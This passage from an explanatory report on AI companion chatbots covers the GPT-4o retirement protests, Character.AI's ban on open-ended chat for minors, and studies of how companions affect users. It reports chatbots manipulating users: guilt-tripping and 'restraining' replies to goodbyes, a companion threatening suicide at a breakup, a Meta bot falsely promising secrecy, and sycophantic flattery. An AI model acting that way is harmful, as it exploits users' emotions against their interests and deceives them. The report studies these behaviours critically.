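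Outside developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the paid service that connects its models to other software. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign to save the model was still running in October 2026, when OpenAI was about to withdraw the oldest API version. The model will leave the API altogether on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

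### What the protesters wanted

Two studies of posts with the hashtag #Keep4o help explain the protest. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. One person, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% used the language of rights, compared with 15% of other posts. Lai suggests that the forced switch helped turn private grief into a collective protest, though an association between words in posts can't prove this. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes similar reactions from Japanese users, one of whom had cried all morning.

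Wu studied a much larger set of posts, 61,846 in 38 languages, published between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% the way it responded and 29% users' rights. Among posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% for access to the model and only 1% for compensation. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, and has so far checked only its classification of reasons, on a sample of 200, so the percentages are approximate. They also describe the most committed users, since 6,270 accounts wrote all the posts.

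*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) draws on research about attachment to interpret the protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of what the new models could do. That seems too quick, because a person can be grieving and still be right that OpenAI should have given them some warning. Some of the posters Lai studied had also built GPT-4o into their businesses and lost a working method overnight.

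### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI went further. On 29 October 2025, while facing a lawsuit over a 14-year-old user's suicide, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit in stages. Teenagers could still create things such as videos and stories with characters. The company also introduced age assurance, which estimates or verifies whether a user is an adult.

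Character.AI apologised to its teenage users, who by its own count made up less than a tenth of its users. Some publicly mourned their characters, while others thought the ban would do them good. The company kept to its deadline. Teenagers probably had less leverage than the GPT-4o subscribers, because Character.AI would lose relatively few customers by banning them and faced a serious legal risk if it did not.

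### When a safer chatbot hurts its users

Luka and OpenAI both had some reason to think the version they removed was risky. A regulator had complained about Replika and children. Wu recounts that OpenAI had described GPT-5 as an improvement over GPT-4o on "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". In November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning its behaviour did not match closely enough what its developers should want. But after users protested, Luka restored the old version within two months and OpenAI within a week. OpenAI offered GPT-4o to paying users for the next six months.

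Changing a companion chatbot can harm users, but so can leaving it as it is. A companion may be harming someone who would be devastated to lose it, so a desperate plea to keep it could come from either a helpful relationship or a damaging one. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. The warning has some merit, but an operator that took it too far could dismiss every complaint as a symptom of unhealthy attachment, including one from a person the chatbot had helped through depression.

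Outsiders also can't easily tell when a change is about safety. Operators save money by retiring old models, and OpenAI publicly attributed one such decision to low usage but privately attributed it partly to risk. Protest is a poor way to correct these decisions, because it favours people who are organised or who pay. Luka gave the old Replika back only to existing users, and OpenAI gave GPT-4o back only to subscribers. Safety doesn't seem to justify these limits, since a subscription does not make an unsafe version safer and there is no clear reason to withhold a safe one from everyone else.

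### Notice, gradual change, export and continued access

The simplest proposal is to give users notice. After the August 2025 backlash, Platformer argued that users should get at least several months' notice before a model disappears, unless the model could cause catastrophic harm. They could use the time to save conversations, try alternatives and say goodbye. One of Lai's posters regretted not getting to say goodbye.

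But a fixed period would keep bad versions in service as well as good ones. If the rule covered updates, the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025 might have stayed in service until the summer, because its harm was serious but not catastrophic. The exception should therefore include any serious risk to users. Operators could abuse this broader exception unless they had to show their evidence to someone outside the company. Notice also gives opponents time to organise. Wu found that posts increased rapidly after the January announcement and peaked around the retirement. This is inconvenient for the operator, but people affected by a decision may reasonably want to object before it takes effect.

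Operators could also make changes gradually, as Character.AI did with its daily limit, or let people try a new personality alongside the old one. De Freitas and colleagues recommend that companies test updates for continuity before releasing them, perhaps with psychologists and users. Their experiments varied what changed but not how fast, so they offer no evidence that a slow change hurts less. A slow change is also harder to detect, so it only makes sense if the operator tells people about it. If a companion becomes slightly colder each week, the user may wonder what they did wrong, and an operator could use the same method to make a companion more possessive.

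A third proposal is portability, which would let users export a companion's description, memories and chat history to another service. Some people already do this by hand. When another companion app, Soulmate, closed, some users tried to "reincarnate" their companions elsewhere, according to research by Jaime Banks that Lai cites. An export file would be cheap to provide, and operators might treat users better if leaving were easier.

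The file does not include the model, so a different model could read every saved note about Rui and still sound like a stranger. Lai calls this problem "platform-bound companionship" and found few stories of migration among the protesters, many of whom thought of their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. The file would also create a privacy risk, because it would gather a person's most intimate disclosures in one place, along with details about friends and relatives who never agreed to this, and the next operator might be less careful with it. It could also carry over the instructions behind the behaviour that the first operator was trying to stop.

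Continued access to the old model would preserve more of the relationship. De Freitas and colleagues suggest a version history that lets users go back, and Lai suggests archives or optional access to old models. Judging by the experiment with the cold companion, this would relieve some of the distress, but the operator would have to keep computers and staff available for a shrinking group of users. A higher price could cover the cost, but it wouldn't solve the safety problem, since the people most attached to a harmful model would be the ones who kept using it.

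Access to a retired model can also be more limited than it seems. The last fixed version of GPT-4o in OpenAI's API dates from November 2024. Wu notes that OpenAI removed the later version, which ChatGPT users had known, from the API four days after it retired the model in ChatGPT. People who rebuilt their companion through the API after that got an older personality. Caswell (2026) reports in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that companies seldom delete retired models altogether, and that at least one keeps them in storage. A company could bring a stored model back later, but storage doesn't help users in the meantime.

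In October 2026 a campaigner known as BlueBeba asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights so that others could run the model. BlueBeba did not ask for the training data or methods, and compared the request to keeping a dish without demanding the recipe, QbitAI reports. OpenAI would no longer have to run the model, but neither OpenAI nor anyone else could withdraw it if it turned out to be harming people. The weights would not include OpenAI's filters and crisis routing. Most users would have to rent such a large model from a hosting company, which could change the system prompt.

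## Do operators use emotional replies to exploit users?

Luka, OpenAI and Character.AI upset users by taking a companion away, but an operator can also make a companion hard to leave. If a user types "I'm off to bed" and the companion answers "You're leaving already?", the operator may gain a few more minutes of attention and perhaps a sale.

An operator exploits users when it turns their feelings to its own advantage and at their expense. An operator whose companion comforts a lonely subscriber makes money from loneliness, but this isn't exploitation under that definition because the subscriber gets something worth paying for. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes an exploitative design as one that uses people's impulse to build and tend relationships so that they act in the product's interest instead of their own.

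### Tactic, by-product or role-play

Someone at the company may have designed a chatbot's clingy reply as a tactic. When users try to leave the companion app Cute AI, it gives them a choice between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly", according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*. Those are menu options, so a person presumably wrote or at least approved them.

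Emotional replies may instead be a by-product of training for engagement. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and over 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. This is a correlation, and people who are already absorbed may invite such messages. But if declarations of love do prolong conversations, training like Chai's would favour them.

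An emotional reply may also be ordinary role-play. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) note in *Playing Games with My Heart* that the app Linky has a category of "Yandere" characters, whose love is possessive and violent. A user who picks one has little reason to object to a jealous reply. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of chatbot behaviour, counts remarks such as "I thought you forgot about me" as engagement hooks but has a separate instruction for users who asked for a companion.

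Role-play is a weaker excuse when the user didn't know what they were choosing. Chen and Hiniker interviewed a woman who began a romance with a character on Character.AI. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill man in a book, but the woman hadn't read it, and the character seemed like a gentleman at first. When she tried to break up with him, he threatened to kill himself.

Rauh and colleagues call an interface a "dark pattern" if it steers users against their own welfare and to the company's benefit, whatever the designer intended. That definition makes sense for measuring what users experience, but blame depends on whether the company planned the reply, failed to notice it or gave users what they had asked for.

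### How companions answer a goodbye

The most systematic evidence concerns goodbyes. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched chat records for 60 farewell expressions, including "gtg", and found at least one in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. The share rose with the length of the conversation and sometimes exceeded 50%. Operators can therefore use a goodbye as a sign that a user, often an engaged one, is about to leave.

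The team then audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 responses per app. On Replika they made a new profile for each conversation, and on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI they chose popular characters at random. Two people independently judged whether each response was emotionally manipulative, and they rarely disagreed.

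The researchers classed 59% of PolyBuzz's responses as manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4% across these five commercial apps. They found no manipulative responses from the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness companion made by a public benefit corporation, which is a company legally committed to a social purpose.

The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", although no human user took part in the audit. The rates are probably what a new user would encounter after a few minutes, but they may not hold for someone who has talked to the same companion for two years.

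### Do people stay?

To test whether such replies work, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and received one of six replies at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table combines these results with those of the audit. Some replies in the audit used more than one tactic, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

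| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in audit | Messages sent after reply | Seconds stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral goodbye) | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 0.2 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 3.6 | 98 |
| Physical restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.6 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.5 | 55 |
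| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.9 | 42 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The paper's headline figure is a 14-fold increase in engagement, but that is a multiple of a very small number, because people sent almost nothing after the neutral reply. The most effective tactic drew about three more messages and kept people less than a minute and a half longer, though that could still be valuable to an operator with millions of users. The neutral reply gave people nothing to answer, while "I want to say one more thing" is hard to leave unanswered. A comparison with a friendly question would have shown how much of the effect came from ordinary politeness.

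Participants also rated how the reply had made them feel. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the promise of one more thing. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, which suggests that some stayed only long enough to tell Jessie off. Guilt and enjoyment didn't help explain either behavior. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and participants repeated that they were leaving in three quarters of them. Many were polite, but others weren't, including one who wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

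A second experiment with 1,160 people tested only the promise of one more thing. It worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen, so it did not depend on a long relationship. Participants were more curious than those who got a neutral goodbye, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing more than that group did. This is the best evidence in the paper that the tactic serves the operator and not the user. Novelists also use cliffhangers to keep people reading, but chatbot users get this message just after saying they want to stop.

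Some replies in the table are less sinister than others. A host might say "You're leaving already?" to a guest out of politeness. Counting only emotional neglect, such as begging the user to stay, and physical restraint, such as pretending to grab the user's arm, the rate on the five commercial apps falls from 37.4% of goodbyes to at most 13%, which is still high.

### What clingy replies cost the operator

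If clingy replies drove customers away, operators would have a reason to remove them. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on a fictional app and rated, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after physical restraint, 70 after emotional neglect and 60 after pressure to respond. It was 48 after "You're leaving already?" and 43 after the promise of one more thing, neither reliably different from the neutral goodbye.

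So the tactic that kept people longest did the operator no measurable harm. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting it. But in his own data, participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. They seem to have noticed something but not minded enough to want to leave.

Publicity may help a little. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) quotes a user who learned about manipulative goodbyes and began to move away from such apps. But competition seems more likely to eliminate crude tactics than effective ones. De Freitas advised companies in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* to reconsider these tactics, or at least to use only some of them. An operator could read the paper as a guide to which ones to keep.

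Wired asked the five companies about the study's findings for an October 2025 article, excerpted in Briefly's *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye*. Character.AI said it had not reviewed the study. Replika said it would look at the paper's methods, and that its companion lets users log off easily and even encourages breaks. Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz did not respond.

### Did anyone intend this?

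De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the replies came from training, developers' instructions or an unplanned effect of fine-tuning, or whether the designers were aware of them. On Replika, Luka sets the starting personality, so the company can't attribute the app's 31% rate of such replies to a character made by another user. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked characters at random, and some of the possessive replies were probably role-play, which the audit did not separate from the rest.

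Chai's researchers had openly trained a system to maximise engagement, yet Chai had the lowest rate of clingy goodbyes among the five commercial apps. Either training for engagement doesn't always produce them, or Chai had changed its methods by 2025. Flourish, a wellness app, scored zero, which shows that an operator can avoid them, but one app isn't enough to establish why the others didn't.

Whatever the origin of the behaviour, ignorance is a poor defence once the results are public. A company can test its chatbot in an afternoon by sending it a few hundred goodbyes. If the company finds that the chatbot sends messages begging users to stay and doesn't change this, it has in effect adopted the tactic.

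The experiments provide even less evidence about lasting harm. Each participant received one such reply from a chatbot they had just started using, and nobody followed up with them later. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion, so "addictive" may be the wrong word for these products in general.

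### What later audits found

Studies published in 2026 found similar behaviour but did not repeat the measurement. In November 2025 Rauh and colleagues tested Replika, Nomi, Linky, Paradot and HiWaifu by telling a companion on each app that they were going to unsubscribe and delete it. Nomi's replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and added that it would miss the user deeply. Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?", and Replika's asked the reason for cancelling. HiWaifu's was slightly reproachful but walked away, while Paradot's sent only a picture of itself with a blank expression. These are single replies, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not how often it happens.

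Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, and most of them shared excerpts from their chats. Some companions pleaded or made threats, while others were gentler. When one woman told her Replika that she wanted to go out and meet people, it agreed that this might be good for her, then added, "But until then, you always have me." A man's ChatGPT companion told him to enjoy his day at school and said it wanted to hear about it that night. Chen and Hiniker class this as coaxing, but many people would be glad to hear it from a partner. Their sample is too small and self-selected to show how common either kind of reply is.

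An earlier test by ParentsTogether Action (2025), an American advocacy group, is more worrying because it used accounts registered to children. Researchers recorded 173 instances of what they called emotional manipulation and addiction on Character.AI. In some, bots claimed to feel abandoned while the child was away.

None of these studies contradicts the farewell audit, but none repeated its test of sending hundreds of goodbyes to the same apps. The exact rates still come from one team's work and may be out of date, since operators can change the apps' replies overnight.

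*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, recommends that operators stop using simulated distress, implied neglect or guilt as default responses to a goodbye, according to 404 Media. Because the recommendation covers only defaults, adults would still be free to ask for a melodramatic character who can't bear to see them go.

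### Intimacy behind a paywall

The way companion apps sell things is clearer evidence of intent, because someone has to design the pricing. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika, Linky and Paradot have levels that track the user's "relationship" with a character, and that higher levels unlock features such as greater intimacy. Replika shows the companion's avatar behind its subscription offers, and the companion reacts happily when the user buys it something. Paradot displayed a message saying that the companion was forming memories, then showed an offer to upgrade when the tester tried to read them.

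An operator exploits users when it encourages an attachment and then charges for relief from distress that its own product caused. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that when she quarrelled with her companion on an app called BIMOBIMO, he would block her and she would have to win him back. The quarrels quickly used up her free messages, "and then you have to pay for more." Charging for romance is not exploitative in itself, and if an adult knows the price and wants the product, it's hard to say what the operator has done wrong.

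This is only one user's account, and the company may not have planned the quarrels. But it set the message limit, and it could easily stop counting messages during an argument that its chatbot started. Users can spend large sums. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, mentions a widely covered case of a husband who spent $10,000 in-app on a virtual girlfriend.

### Messages nobody asked for

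Unprompted messages let an operator reach users who have left the app. Rauh and colleagues received dozens of notifications a day from Linky, most of them suggestive, and had to change at least four settings on two screens to stop them. Linky and Paradot also gave users in-app currency for turning on notifications. A Character.AI user told Chen and Hiniker that while she was visiting her boyfriend, her chatbot companion messaged her, "why are you with a person and not me right now?"

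Such messages don't always work. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes a companion system whose users answered only 22% of its unprompted messages within an hour, compared with 73% of its ordinary replies. The system was also designed to limit these messages. It generated more than 56,000 possible messages but sent fewer than 1% of them, and its rules included holding messages back late at night or when the user hadn't answered earlier ones. A commercial operator could adopt the same rules, so an app that sends dozens of messages a day does so by its operator's choice.

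### What operators do with secrets

People tell companion chatbots things they would not type into a search engine, and the operator usually keeps a copy. In 404 Media's account of the report by Joshi and colleagues, a tester asked a Meta chatbot to promise not to tell anyone, and it replied, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul." The chatbot could not keep that promise, because the conversation was available to Meta. If the operator benefits from the disclosure, this is a fairly clear case of exploitation, because the user is relying on a false promise when they confide.

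The apps' written terms on data are often no better. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky and Nomi reserved the right to use data for "any purpose", and that HiWaifu's terms did not make clear whether the company shared users' messages with third parties. Browning reports that companion apps are among the worst apps for tracking users and passing their data to advertisers. In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million, partly because it did not clearly tell Replika's users what data it collected and why.

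An operator puts users at risk by storing what they say, even if it has no wish to exploit them. In October 2024 the companion service Muah.ai revealed that a hacker had stolen a large database of conversations, many of them sexually explicit. These cases show loose terms, false assurances and poor security. None shows an operator timing a sale around something a user confided, such as a recent bereavement, though an operator that stores such messages could do so.

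### Advertising inside the conversation

Advertising could give operators a reason to use those means. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried adverts when De Freitas and colleagues tested them, and HiWaifu played an unskippable full-screen video every time users opened a chat. Nobody could mistake that video for the companion's own opinion. But if a user said she hadn't slept since her mother died, and her companion tenderly recommended a herbal tea whose maker had paid for the mention, she would probably take the recommendation as care.

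Figueroa argues that the law should prohibit undisclosed promotion in emotional conversations and firmly separate commercial talk from the rest. The argument draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that each social setting has its own norms about what information may be shared and for what purpose. Someone confiding in a companion reasonably believes they are in a relationship rather than a shop, even if they pay for the app. The loss from one biased recommendation may be trivial, but Figueroa contends that over millions of conversations the practice would transfer a great deal of money from users and leave them unable to trust the conversation itself.

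A label such as "sponsored" would deal with the secrecy and is the easier remedy, but it may not be enough. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Karpas that nearly all users know they are talking to a chatbot, but that knowing this doesn't change how they respond. A label might likewise not change how users respond to a recommendation from a companion they love. Operators could go further by separating adverts from ordinary conversation, either by placing them outside the chat or by letting the companion discuss paid products only in a shopping mode that the user opens.

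The boundary would sometimes be hard to draw. A user may ask a companion which running shoes to buy, and an honest answer helps her, so the rule should depend on whether anyone paid for the answer, not on whether it mentions a product. The rule should also cover the operator's own sales. Rauh and colleagues repeatedly found companion apps promoting their own subscriptions, and a rule aimed only at outside advertisers would still let a companion tell a grieving user that it could comfort her better if she upgraded.

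## What do emotionally engaging replies do to users?

Researchers can test whether a companion comforts a grieving user, and for how long. The farewell experiments followed people for only a few minutes after one clingy reply, but other trials have lasted weeks. These longer trials suggest that warm replies briefly improve people's mood and make them more attached, but that most people are no healthier after a month. Some users feel less alone, and a minority probably end up worse off, though nobody has reliably measured how large that minority is.

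### Turning warmth up and down

The most informative trial varied how strongly a chatbot's replies sought a relationship with the user, which is something an operator controls. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted this trait in Llama 3.1, one of Meta's open-weight models. The warmest version joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and took a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and impersonal.

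The researchers did this with a steering vector instead of a system prompt. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another such list that software adds to them. If h is the model's internal state at one layer and v is the vector, the steered state is h + λv, where λ (lambda) is the dose. The researchers assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding reply, then trained v so that adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At a dose of 0, the model behaves as Meta released it.

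Steering also stopped participants from changing the chatbot's manner themselves. In simulated conversations, requests such as "act more like a tool" moved prompted models by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, but moved steered models by less than 0.25 points.

The main trial ran in the spring of 2025 with 2,028 adults, chosen to match the British population in age, gender and race. Each talked to one randomly assigned version of the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned the topic, either personal and emotional matters or British politics, and whether it kept notes on earlier conversations. About 90% of participants finished. A separate group of 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again a month later.

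The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is engaging | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| The AI is helpful | +0.2 (not a reliable difference) | Gap stayed about the same |
| The AI understands me | +10.3 | Fell, and faster with warmer versions |
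| I'm sad that this week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Rose, and faster with warmer versions |
| The AI is more a friend than a tool | +14.5 | Little change after the first week |
| I will seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only before and after |

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship peaked at a warmth dose of about +0.5 and were lower at +1, perhaps because people found so much emotion from a machine off-putting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were warmer. The median 2025 model matched a dose of about +0.28. An operator could therefore maximise attachment with a chatbot somewhat warmer than those already common, without making it as extreme as Ani.

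### Liking less, wanting more

Addiction researchers distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but they diverged in this trial. As the weeks passed, participants found the warm versions less engaging and the cold versions more engaging. Yet the warm versions left them increasingly sad when each week's conversations ended. At the end of the study, 44% chose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session.

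Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly be a reaction to that loss rather than a sign of a need that had been growing all month.

The team also looked at individuals and found that liking trended down while wanting trended up for 23% of participants, which it treated as a sign of dependency. It compared groups using the "number needed to harm", which is 1 divided by the difference in risk. This number was 23 for warm versions compared with cold ones, meaning that one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The number was 11, a difference of about 9 points, for people who discussed emotional subjects with a warm version compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

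The main analysis used only the direction of each person's trend, so a slight trend counted as much as a steep one. Many users of the cold versions also showed the same pattern. These figures therefore do not mean that one user in 23 becomes addicted.

Warm versions made no detectable difference to participants' health. The estimated effect on emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. A standard deviation is a measure of how much people typically differ from the average. Warmth had no reliable effect on loneliness and social ties either. People felt slightly better just after a warm conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. Those who discussed emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.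 A comparison with people in a separate single-session study suggests that the emotional conversations did no harm and the political ones did some good, though people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

Users find warmth most attractive at first, so an operator that trains its model by rewarding replies people rate highly in a single conversation will overestimate how much users will enjoy that warmth a month later. Users in OpenAI's small trial of the flattering April 2025 update also liked it at first.

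The trial is good evidence about how moderate use affects ordinary adults, but much weaker evidence about devoted users. Participants received £12 an hour to talk briefly to a chatbot they hadn't chosen, whereas a devoted user of Replika may talk for hours to one they have shaped for years.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier trial of similar length, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups. The results cover the 981 people who completed the study, out of 2,539 recruited.

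On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from the season or the holidays.

For the same amount of use, people who had either voice, including the engaging one, were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who typed. Among people who were highly dependent after the first week, the engaging voice was followed by lower dependence than text. This seems to conflict with the steering trial, but the two studies varied different things. Fang and colleagues mainly changed how expressive ChatGPT sounded, and their automated analysis found that the text conversations were the most emotional. A cheerful voice is different from a chatbot that claims to have missed the user, though people might call both "warm".

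Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people having a bad month may have turned to ChatGPT more often.

### Do companions relieve loneliness?

The best evidence that companion chatbots help users comes from short experiments. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found that a brief chat with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as a chat with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos did. Participants who used a companion daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. The companion seemed to help mainly by making people feel heard. Emotionally engaging replies can therefore benefit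 users, at least in the short term.

Longer studies are less encouraging. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that the 21-day trial comparing a companion with word games found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. People who wanted social contact tended to see the companion as more human, and people who saw it that way reported that it had more influence on their dealings with others.

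UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a University of British Columbia trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal, although the researchers had designed it to be an ideal friend. One possible reason is that chatbot conversations don't provide the sense of "being known by another person", as a researcher named Epley told Fortune (2026).

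First-semester students may be unusually easy to help this way because they are surrounded by other people who want friends. A housebound widower might not have a willing stranger to text, so for him it may be fairer to compare a companion chatbot with spending the evening alone.

The purpose of the app also matters. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of Flourish, the wellness companion that produced no manipulative farewells in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues. American students with access to it reported less loneliness and a stronger sense of belonging than students on a waiting list. Flourish uses conversation to lead people into short wellbeing exercises, so the trial doesn't show that open-ended companionship would work as well. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* makes the same distinction, describing the evidence for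 structured therapy chatbots as stronger than the "emerging" evidence that companions relieve loneliness.

Asia Times mentions a 2025 study of Chinese companion chatbot users, which found that frequent use was associated with less loneliness and better wellbeing but also with more dependence, and that the dependence did not cancel out the benefits.

### Flattery and time with other people

A companion chatbot that comforts someone may also affect how they feel about their friends. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this in a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Some participants discussed personal dilemmas every other day with a chatbot that either agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group used no AI.

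People who used the flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group, averaging 5.51 instead of 5.70 on a 7-point scale. They spent just as much time with other people, but felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them. This narrower gap statistically explained about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The effect is small, and the researchers had labelled this measure exploratory in advance, so another team should repeat the study.

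In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% picked the flattering chatbot, far more than the one-third expected by chance, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Most people therefore preferred the style that made people less content with their friends, so an operator that gives users what they choose could make their lives slightly worse without deceiving anyone.

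In another 2026 trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than 30 such services in their browsers. Among 625 participants, the two-week group was 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people face to face. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Some participants had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT.

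More than 84% of these people used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so emotional replies can't be the main explanation. A chatbot can displace human contact just by being useful, and making its replies colder wouldn't prevent that. The result is also weaker evidence than randomisation would usually provide, because participants knew which group they were in and the groups had different completion rates. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, probably in part because the two-week group could earn far more.

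The best long-term evidence about a dedicated companion app is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively or confided in them more spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Chatbot use at the first survey did not directly predict wellbeing a year later. The links between chatbot use, human contact and wellbeing all come from the second survey, so people may have turned to Character.AI because their social lives had already shrunk.

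### How an average can hide harm

Most of these effects are small, and several are indistinguishable from zero, but they may not be small for everyone, because use is very uneven. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection and dependence, without any human reading them. Even among about 6,000 very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never showed a given sign. It appeared regularly only in the tenth of these users who showed it most, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations.

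The same was true in the trial with MIT. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, while the heaviest user averaged 28. The 10% of participants who used ChatGPT most became clearly more dependent and socialised less. Phang and colleagues therefore recommend studying particular groups of users as well as the average.

The steering trial could have shown no average effect even if warm replies left a small group of users much worse off. Suppose warm replies worsened the emotional health of 4% of users by a full standard deviation, which would be a serious decline, and did not affect the rest. The average would fall by 0.04 standard deviations, which is within the trial's margin of error. Nothing in the trial shows that this happened, and an equally large benefit to a small group would be just as hard to detect.

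Rare, severe harms are even harder to detect. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if none of 2,000 people in a trial suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 in 2,000. Among 100 million users, that rate would mean about 150,000 people harmed.

### How many users are in crisis?

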